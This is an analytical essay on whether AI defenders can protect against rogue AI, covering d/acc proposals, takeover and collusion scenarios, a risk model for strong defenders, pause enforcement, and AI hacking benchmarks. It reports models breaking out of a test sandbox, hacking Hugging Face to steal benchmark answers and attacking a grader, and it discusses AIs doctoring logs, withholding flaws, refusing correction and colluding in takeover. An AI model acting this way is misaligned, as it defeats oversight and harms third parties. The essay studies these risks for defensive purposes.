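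The honest defenders must also be nearly as capable as the rogue AI, and Buterin himself has doubts about whether they would be. In 2024 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth itself speeds up, the leader pulls away. For example, if capability doubles every six months, an AI with a three-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If AIs speed up research until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. Buterin added that if somebody makes a sudden leap, they might find all the later improvements before anyone else does.

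*Could a company overpower nations* describes the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as having stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain's rivals trail by three to nine months. The forum post also warns that trying to keep companies level would make safety harder, because a company in a tight race has less time for it.

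Buterin proposes slowing the leaders down and helping others catch up. He favours public AI projects and is wary of hostility to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though he does not want to speed up the frontier just because the work is open. He would also make the owners of hacked equipment liable when an AI uses it to do catastrophic harm, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he suggests building industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign off every week, so that the world's computing power could be cut by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

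That is enormous authority for someone who distrusts central control to propose, but no AI would hold it. The three bodies could only pause AI development or let it continue, and any one of them could impose a pause. They could not use the signatures to stop one country's chips while keeping another's running. Buterin regards the scheme as a stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

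He was still making the case in December 2026, in an essay replying to Scott Alexander. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes him as rejecting "Plan C", under which a supposedly safe company would seek a decisive lead. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argued that the plan could create mistrust even among laboratories that care about safety. One of his alternatives was to split up model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, presumably so that no single institution holds a complete copy.

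### Who would build the armour?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the July essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it point by point. He agreed that betting on one AI hegemon was a bad idea and said he wanted international regulation of AI instead. But he did not accept that people can always protect targets instead of catching attackers. Societies catch murderers because they can't feasibly make everyone murder-proof, though a world where they could would be better. He thought misaligned AIs might be tolerable as long as they were not the most powerful ones. He also argued that hardening doesn't stop an army. Even with an unhackable power grid, France would still have to beat the robots and drones that Consensus-1 could build with the combined industry of America and China.

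His more serious objection is that by then nobody else might be left to build the defences. He imagines the leading companies buying, merging with or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that misaligned AIs and their offshoots would be designing nearly all new technology, including the wearable devices meant to protect people. He fears that even a trustworthy AI would lose if it were six months behind, because the leading AI might think of a strategy the trustworthy one had missed or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one another, but he expects the extra work of making an AI safe to delay a careful company by longer than that.

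Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, because both a takeover and the infrastructure for it would take years to build. If so, the world would be much better off with one company that had solved alignment, even if the rest had not, and governments would have a reason not to merge all their AI projects into one. This is a good answer to the scenario of a sudden robot army, but a weaker one to hacking or persuasion, which need no factories. Physical delays also slow defenders, since fitting filters in millions of buildings would take years. These delays therefore favour whoever starts first, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that defenders would. He asked why nobody had yet built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots.

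Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, thought that having many companies would not be enough either. In *AI 2027* the best AIs all belong to one coalition, and they could fail to invent a defence that would block their takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Even with hundreds of leading companies, he wrote, "they'd all be training AI with similar methods and similar data."

Demski gave no measurements of how strongly such failures are correlated, but the correlation matters more to Buterin's plan than the number of defenders does. Suppose, in the example above, that half of each AI's 20% risk comes from a flaw in the common training recipe, which ruins all five at once. The chance that nobody has an honest defender is then about 10%, not 0.03%. A sixth AI would barely help if it were made in the same way, but it might help a lot if it were made differently. AIs that are loyal to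 different owners can still share a flaw. If a thousand towns each adapted the same open-weight model, their defenders might all have the same flaw. Buterin is more likely to get the benefit he wants if some defences, such as air filters, contain no AI.

Davidson thought that people might notice if an AI withheld its best work. A company that wanted protective technology could ask the AI for its 50 most promising ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. The test can catch only omissions that people are clever enough to notice, and an AI that failed it might learn to hide its omissions better. Davidson doubted that a company would run the test and was unsure how much it would help.

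Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list ways for OpenAI to guard against concentrated power, and he thought it plausible that the company was pursuing none of their top ten. That doesn't convince people that OpenAI is evil, because they can't tell bad intentions from an ordinary difference over priorities. In the same way, he thought, an AI could fund many impressive protective projects except those that would actually stop it, and the few employees who suspected it would never persuade the rest. Lukas Finnveden answered that a company's staff have far more control over their AI than a few activists have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company wanted the defences and distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it.

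### If several AIs are misaligned

Finnveden raised a different problem for a world of many defenders. If there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, he expects them to be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. They would not need to share a goal, because each could gain more by joining in than by protecting people from the others.

Davidson asked why AIs would side with each other instead of with people. A plot among AIs fails if one of them reveals it, and people can offer rewards for doing so. People can back their offers with courts and contracts, whereas AIs planning to break the law have less reason to trust one another's promises. Finnveden favoured trying such deals but thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. Davidson replied that a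 few people might be able to make a credible offer, and that a small share might satisfy some AIs. He agreed that people might well be worse than superintelligent AIs at seeing which deals were worth making. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought deals were hopeless because people could not enforce them against a superintelligence, and any tool it gave them for checking its honesty would be a trick.

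The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has written a story about this, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development. OpenBrain's misaligned AI lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's misaligned AI, much as Finnveden feared. A rival company's AI, Elara-3, is aligned. The US government orders the two American AIs to test each other, and although the misaligned one has doctored its logs, the government becomes suspicious enough to shut it down. By then copies have escaped, and other countries are soon running them. After a military crisis, the three AIs make a bargain in which humanity survives but keeps only a quarter of the resources of space. The writers made alignment slightly easier than in *AI 2027* and the US government somewhat more competent, so the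 story is not evidence of how such a contest would end. But it suggests that spreading power out may not last. To enforce the bargain, the AIs build a new AI that runs on most of the world's AI chips, and until it is ready, governments conduct intense surveillance to find hidden data centres and laboratories.

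## The view that the risk of a strong defender must be accepted

Filtering the air in millions of buildings and repairing the world's software would take years, and a dangerous AI might arrive first. Some people would therefore build a strong defender even though it could take over, because they expect going without one to be worse.

### Racing through a minefield

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, described the choice in 2022 as the "deployment problem". A company about to build an extremely powerful AI may end up with a system that has dangerous goals if it hurries, but somebody less careful may get there first if it waits. Even if its system is both powerful and safe, the company must decide what to do about others who may still be building dangerous ones. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield where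 a single mine could endanger all the racers.

Karnofsky hopes that at every stage the cautious developers together will be strong enough to "contain" the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. If the cautious developers refuse to build anything, the incautious ones will probably have the strongest systems, and nobody will be able to contain them. He advises cautious developers to hold a system back until it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and then to use it urgently. Its uses would be much the same as those on Carlsmith's list, from repairing software to helping governments interfere with dangerous projects.

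Karnofsky also points out that this reasoning could easily go wrong. A developer should deploy its system if holding back is riskier, but both risks are hard to measure, and it is tempting for a developer to believe that its own system is safer than everyone else's. Testing may not settle the matter, because training an AI out of dangerous behaviour could teach it to behave well only while people can still stop it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned what his daughters were like only once he had given them his kingdom. A strong defender would have that kind of power as soon as it was deployed.

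Anthropic adopted a version of this argument as company policy in 2026. In February it dropped an earlier commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change, took "significant responsibility" for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Some commenters on that post saw the old commitment as a promise people had relied on, and one complained that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment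 whenever it likes.

A company that falls far behind the frontier can't build a defender strong enough to matter, though staying at the frontier isn't the same as building one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, connects the two in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or used maliciously.

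In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley imagines a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it moves quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else in the race does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But if its main rival believes the same about itself, at least one of them is wrong, and both keep going.

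### Attackers who can afford to fail

Computer security gives a more concrete reason to doubt that modest defences will hold. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scarcity of skilled hackers has been protecting everyone. Attackers took months to steal data from the credit agency Equifax. Because skilled work is so expensive, criminals have either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same crude attack to thousands. A small clinic with unusual appointment software was hardly worth a skilled hacker's time.

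Suppose, for illustration, that a successful attack on such a clinic brings in $5,000. An attacker who spent $20,000 of an expert's time on a tailored attack would lose money. But if an AI agent can make an attempt for $2 and succeeds once in a hundred tries, each success costs $200. The attacker can try ten thousand clinics, fail at 9,900 of them, and still make a profit of $480,000.

Agents also save criminals money after the break-in. Criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, partly because studying each victim was too expensive. An agent could read the clinic's documents, images and recordings and work out what the clinic would pay most to recover or keep private. The attackers need not be especially formidable, since Zhuo and colleagues have in mind criminals who want money and have no government backing.

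AI companies try to prevent such attacks by making their models unhelpful to criminals, for example by filtering malicious code out of the training data. Zhuo and colleagues think this filtering fails because many attacks come from reasoning about a system, not from remembering an earlier attack. A model that understands how programs work can find a flaw in software that never appeared in its training data, and an agent with internet access can look up information missing from that data.

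Another method is to train models to refuse harmful requests. But people keep finding new ways to get around these refusals, and an attacker can split a job into steps that each look harmless. Anyone who has a copy of a model can also undo much of this by training it a little more. Attackers who run a model on their own computers can leave out any filter that screens its answers.

These arguments are strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can watch how customers use it and close their accounts if they misuse it. Zhuo and colleagues reply that even these models may leak, or that others will build equivalents. That may well happen eventually, but until then the defenders have a head start.

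Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to use that kind of advantage to train AI agents to hack. The agents would practise in cyber ranges, which are replicas of real networks, where an attack either works or fails and so gives a clear training signal. They would never leave these isolated and closely audited ranges. Defenders would use their discoveries to make repairs and tests, and to develop separate agents that only detect, diagnose and fix problems. Organisations could safely use these separate agents in the outside world.

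So the proposal calls for a defender with dangerous skills but very little authority, and it doesn't support giving a defender the passwords to a country's networks. It does depend on the ranges staying sealed, and the attack on Hugging Face is a reason to worry that they won't. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that the OpenAI agents involved also tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance.

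### When the strong defender is the better bet

The case for accepting the risk is a comparison, and a simple model shows what it turns on. Let p be the chance that the defender's goals are wrong. Let t be the chance that a defender with wrong goals takes over, and let r be the chance that a rival AI causes a catastrophe despite the defence. The defender takes over with probability p·t. If it doesn't, the rival may still succeed, so

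total risk = p·t + (1 − p·t)·r

The numbers in this comparison of two defenders are illustrative. The weak defender looks for software flaws and reports them to people. It would have a 5% chance of taking over if its goals were wrong (t = 0.05), and it leaves a 20% chance that a rival causes a catastrophe (r = 0.20). The strong defender can isolate networks and break into enemy servers without asking. It cuts the chance of a catastrophe caused by a rival to 2% (r = 0.02), but it would have a 90% chance of taking over if its goals were wrong (t = 0.9).

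| Chance that the defender's goals are wrong (p) | Total risk with the weak defender | Total risk with the strong defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

The weak defender's total is 0.20 + 0.04p, which hardly changes with p because a weak defender can do little harm. The strong defender's total is 0.02 + 0.882p. The two totals are equal when p is about 0.21. Below that value the strong defender is the better choice, even though it could take over, and above it the weak defender is better.

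So critics who show that a strong defender is dangerous also have to show that p is high enough, or the threat small enough, to make the weak defender safer. If the weak defender left a 50% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, the strong one would be safer until p reached about 0.56. People who expect a hostile superintelligence soon, and doubt that anything weaker could stop it, can therefore favour a strong defender while admitting that it might well be misaligned.

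The owners can also lower t, the strong defender's chance of a successful takeover. If monitoring and a kill switch cut it from 0.9 to 0.3, the break-even point would rise from 0.21 to about 0.71. But such controls may weaken the defence. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AIs would fail to defend against bad ones in many scenarios, partly because people would not trust them enough. A defender that has to wait for permission may act too late. If the controls also raised r from 0.02 to 0.10, the break-even point would be about 0.43, still about twice the original.

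Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He considers extreme measures, including a friendly AI that is not "corrigible", meaning it would not let people correct it or switch it off. Giving up the ability to correct the AI pushes t towards 1, so the outcome depends entirely on its goals being right.

The model ignores any difference in severity between a takeover by the defender and a catastrophe caused by a rival. It also assumes that a misaligned defender with no chance to take over defends as well as an honest one, though the misaligned one might do the work badly or make a deal with the rival.

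More seriously, it treats the threat from rivals as fixed, when building a strong defender may increase it. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices because good recruits ask for them, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads other companies to pursue it too, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. A developer that builds a strong defender to reduce r may already have helped to raise it. Governments face the same problem, because an enemy will see a system that can break into its servers as a weapon.

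### When the threat is also a warning

The biggest complication is that p and r probably rise together. If alignment is easy, a strong defender would be fairly safe but hardly needed, because few AIs will go rogue. If alignment is hard, many rival AIs may go rogue, and people will badly want a strong defender, but they will also have the most reason to distrust it.

Suppose that several rival AIs go rogue and a government doubles its estimate of the threat, so that r is 0.40 with the weak defender and 0.04 with the strong one. If the government leaves p at 0.1, the strong defender looks much safer, with a total risk of 0.13 against 0.40. But the same incidents may show that developers are worse at alignment than previously thought. If p is 0.5, the strong defender's total risk is 0.47 and the weak one's is 0.42. In this example, doubling the threat roughly doubles the highest p that a government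 can tolerate, from 0.21 to 0.43, so the incidents strengthen the case for a strong defender only if they don't raise p by too much.

How much they should raise p depends on why the rival AIs failed. The failures are weak evidence about a careful developer's system if the rivals' makers skipped precautions that everyone knew about, but strong evidence if they used much the same methods as the careful developer. Amodei's optimism fits better with carelessness as the explanation, because he thinks the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". Yet in his September essay he warns against dismissing the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure. Anthropic had had milder incidents of its own, and he thinks every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

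If different developers' failures were largely independent, a rogue AI built by one company would be little evidence that another company's defender would go rogue. But, as with the five guardians, each new developer would also bring another chance of disaster. Carlsmith therefore warns, in a later essay about restraining AI development, that one developer's rush may add to the danger created by a competitor's rush. Independence would give a careful developer more reason to trust its system, but also more reason not to build another powerful AI.

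### Restraint by everyone

If all the developers slowed down, they could reduce both p and r. The extra time would let each of them learn more about alignment, and no rival would be using that time to build something more dangerous. But a developer that slows down alone may reduce p while r goes up.

Carlsmith thinks it may be too gloomy to describe the race, as people often do, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first and 60% if your competitor does. If neither of you rushes, the chance eventually falls to 10%. Suppose, using illustrative values that are not Carlsmith's, that extinction is worth 0, a future that you lead is worth 100, one that your competitor leads is worth 50, and one somewhere between them is worth 75. If your competitor is going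 to rush, winning the race is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to you and letting them win is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20, so you should race. If your competitor is holding back, racing is still worth 50, but holding back is worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5, so you should hold back too.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. A country that announces that its rival is sure to cheat may cause the rival to cheat. The comparison fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will race whatever the other does.

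Waiting also has drawbacks, since safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks each year of delay could easily reduce the risk that much for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

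Amodei has moved partway towards restraint during 2026. In January, in a passage quoted in a LessWrong post about *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was arguing that companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if people used the time to improve alignment.

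His November essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier development. The government could block a dangerous model's release, or its training and use inside the company. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build better ones.

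Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. This is a small example of reducing p and r together, because a rival could use a stolen model as a weapon. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

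Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, partly because other research would continue. Lifland also estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland says the estimates are very uncertain and thinks the one for the training delay is slightly too low. Still, these delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

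Amodei still regards a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and believes people can build it safely. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. They think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, and so would accept some of the risk of a strong AI.

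### Who would enforce it

In January Amodei objected that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because there was no meaningful way to enforce restraint. Karnofsky had similarly warned that incomplete enforcement could put responsible companies at a disadvantage.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, at least about a pause of a few years. Leading AI companies need huge quantities of specialised chips, only a handful of firms can make the chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips and visit the data centres. Governments might even agree to put them where others could easily destroy them if the agreement broke down.

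Research into better algorithms is much harder to police, because a small team can do it in secret. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that helps with research could speed it up again.

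To be confident that nobody anywhere was running such a project, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary" in itself. Stopping a project in a country that refused to cooperate might require cyberattacks or bombing. An agreement would also have to let safe projects go ahead, and the country with the best AI would not want to show its methods to inspectors who might pass them to a rival.

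Enforcing restraint can therefore require much the same capabilities as a strong defender, though enforcement that begins before a hostile superintelligence exists can require less. Inspectors looking for illegal data centres are up against human engineers, who need electricity, chips and buildings, and the inspectors can do much of their work without a powerful AI. A defender that arrives after a hostile superintelligence is already running doesn't have this advantage. Enforcement is most like a strong defender in the version that most worries Carlsmith, in which one country or coalition uses AI to gain overwhelming military power and then forces everyone else to stop. That country or coalition would have to build the strong defender first.

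## Does protecting computers require the skills of an attacker?

The claim that defence and attack require largely the same capabilities is easiest to check in computer security, where AI systems already do both. By the end of 2026, several organisations had measured their performance.

### From flaw to repair

Many break-ins begin with a software flaw, a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended. Suppose a hospital uses a program to open scanned images. Each file begins with a number giving the size of the image, and the program reserves that much memory. If the programmer forgot to check the image's actual size, an image larger than stated will spill into neighbouring memory, an error called a buffer overflow.

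Somebody first has to find the mistake, either by reading the code or by feeding the program strange files until it misbehaves. They then have to confirm it, because many apparent flaws are harmless. For example, another part of the program may reject oversized files before they reach the faulty code. They usually confirm a flaw by building a file that crashes a test copy of the program.

Exploiting the flaw is harder. A crash is only a nuisance, but an attacker who wants control has to put the spilled data where it will make the computer run the attacker's own instructions, and modern computers have several protections against this. Fixing the flaw may take a single line of code that compares the two sizes, though the programmer also has to check that ordinary scans still open and that nobody made the same mistake elsewhere. Every hospital then has to install the new version.

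| Step | What a defender does | What an attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searches its own programs and those it depends on | Searches the programs its victims use |
| Confirming | Triggers the flaw in a test copy | Does the same |
| Exploiting | Builds a working attack in a laboratory to learn how serious the flaw is | Builds an attack that works on other people's machines, and uses it |
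| Repairing | Corrects the code and tests the correction | Has no need to |
| Installing | Gets the correction onto every machine | Hurries to attack machines that lack it |
| After a break-in | Notices the intruder, works out what happened and shuts it out | Hides, collects passwords and moves to other machines |

Attackers and defenders do the same work with the same skills until they have confirmed a flaw. Skill at exploiting flaws also helps defenders, even though they could repair a confirmed flaw without exploiting it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model raises fewer false alarms than its predecessors, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by attacking it. Two security companies that used it, Cloudflare and Palo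 Alto Networks, noticed that it could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, so they knew which minor flaws to repair first.

A real attacker also needs skills that are little use to someone repairing code, such as staying hidden. These may not improve at the same pace as the skills attackers and defenders share. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. This single comparison between two OpenAI models is limited evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that "cyber skill" is a single thing.

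Installing a repair is often the slowest step, and publishing one can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. In July 2003 Microsoft published a repair for a serious flaw in Windows. Many owners had not installed it by August, when the Blaster worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next, began spreading through the flaw. About a week later an unknown author released another worm, Welchia, which broke into computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's repair and restarted the machine. It was set to delete itself in 2004. But Welchia created so much traffic searching for new machines that it clogged many networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps.

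Welchia needed an attacker's skills to repair computers only because it didn't have their owners' permission. Microsoft's update service can install the same repair without exploiting anything, because the owner has already given it access. A defending AI would likewise have to break in if owners didn't cooperate. If they did, it would need much less of an attacker's skill at this step, but it would have standing access to their machines.

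### A model too good at hacking to release

The skills that made Anthropic's Mythos Preview useful to people securing software also made it useful to criminals. Anthropic claimed that the model could find and exploit flaws on its own better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). The company also said that the model had found vulnerabilities in every browser and operating system, and argued that releasing it broadly would probably be a disaster for security (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026).

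Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme named Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports the open-source Linux operating system. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing* reports that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The flaws the model found included one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and one that had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16. People had reviewed some of this code for decades, and automated tools had tested it millions of times.

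Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations.

It is hard to tell how much the model contributed to these discoveries. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. A better model would explain the increase, but so would $100 million of free searching. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked in the world, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview arrived. It found one minor flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. AISLE, a start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise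 several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw may be much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

Epoch AI was more confident about models' ability to exploit flaws. It combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Nearly all these benchmarks measure attack skills. Only one explicitly tests defence, by asking a model to write threat-detection rules. Epoch AI also could not find a good benchmark for spotting flaws in source code on which the best models did not score near the maximum. So researchers know much more precisely how dangerous these models are than how useful they are to defenders.

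If Epoch AI is right, the skill that attackers need most improved sharply, while the skill that defenders need most had already been good for some time. This is mildly encouraging for people who hope to defend with weaker AI. A defender with a large budget and last year's model might find most of what Mythos Preview finds, though people would have to sort through more false alarms. The defender would also take longer to learn which flaws mattered, and in security work that delay can do serious harm.

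### Who gets the model first

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as a "differential access program". Differential access means controlling who can use an AI's cyber skills so that defenders gain more than attackers do. Its advocates distinguish three levels of access. Developers can spread a model with modest skills as widely as possible and even pay defenders to adopt it. They can give a riskier model only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. They can limit the riskiest models to a few defenders whose own security is excellent.

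Whether to grant access depends on the defender as well as the model. A small clinic would struggle to use an expert hacking system safely, so under a strict scheme it would never get one. It would still benefit when a company with access fixed the clinic's software, so advocates favour giving access to software suppliers and security firms whose work protects many others. In the strictest version, a government or AI company keeps the model to itself, uses it to attack clients' networks at their request, and gives them a list of the weaknesses it finds.

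Refusing all help with hacking can also do harm because, as Zhuo and colleagues warned, attackers will probably get capable models anyway. Defenders therefore have only a temporary head start, and they benefit most from it by repairing software before attackers get to it.

Differential access limits who may use a dangerous model. This guards against misuse but does not change the model's own goals. Glasswing gave Mythos Preview access to the code of some of the world's most important software. A model with hostile goals could do its job well there and still withhold a few of the flaws it found, to use later. Other models searching the same code might find them, and the hostile model would still need a way to reach the computers that have them. The risk is therefore much smaller than if the partners had let it run their networks. But it exists even in a programme that most people would regard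 as purely protective, and vetting the customers does not reduce it.

### Attacks on practice networks

An attacker who knows that a program has a flaw still has many steps to complete before taking over a company's network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can carry out the whole sequence on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks.

| Range | What it imitates | Results up to December 2026 |
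|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network, with an attack of 32 steps | An early Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | The later Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded; GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

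Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the results on the two older ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed The Last Ones before April, and by December two models had beaten a much harder network.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. As well as running existing hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to break in, while GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team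 had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack with the released version. No security team was watching the range, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's attacks did not succeed against "fully hardened" targets. That needn't contradict AISI's result, because an intruder may need only one machine that isn't fully hardened, and even a well-run network can contain one.

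AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" cyber rating. OpenAI reserves this rating for models that can either build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general aim.

Security companies already sell penetration tests as a defensive service, in which hired experts break into a client's network and then explain how they did it. This takes the same skills as an attack, and the only difference is that the network's owner has consented. A bank that ran GPT-6.2 Astra against a replica of its own network might get a list of weaknesses for a few hundred dollars. Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos Preview and other leading models did as much penetration testing in under three weeks as the company would expect in a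 year.

The ranges, though, had no defenders trying to detect the intruder and remove it. A case in July 2026 involved both an attacker and defenders.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people publish. OpenAI was running an internal test, ExploitGym, in which a model gets descriptions of 898 real flaws and must turn each one into a working attack. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse and had left off the filters that block risky hacking in its public products.

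The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could do little beyond installing software through an intermediary server. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model found a previously unknown flaw in that server and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen passwords and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its live database. OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark, and it had not asked them to attack anyone outside. It says it has since kept the unreleased model from its researchers and placed strict controls on its research systems, which slow its work. OpenAI concluded in a later technical report that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

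Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models had attacked it, describes the attack from the defender's side. Over a weekend, the intruders took passwords and moved through several internal systems. The company first noticed the attack through an AI model it uses to separate real warnings from routine security data. It then used AI agents to analyze a record of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the passwords the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face thinks this took hours instead of the usual days.

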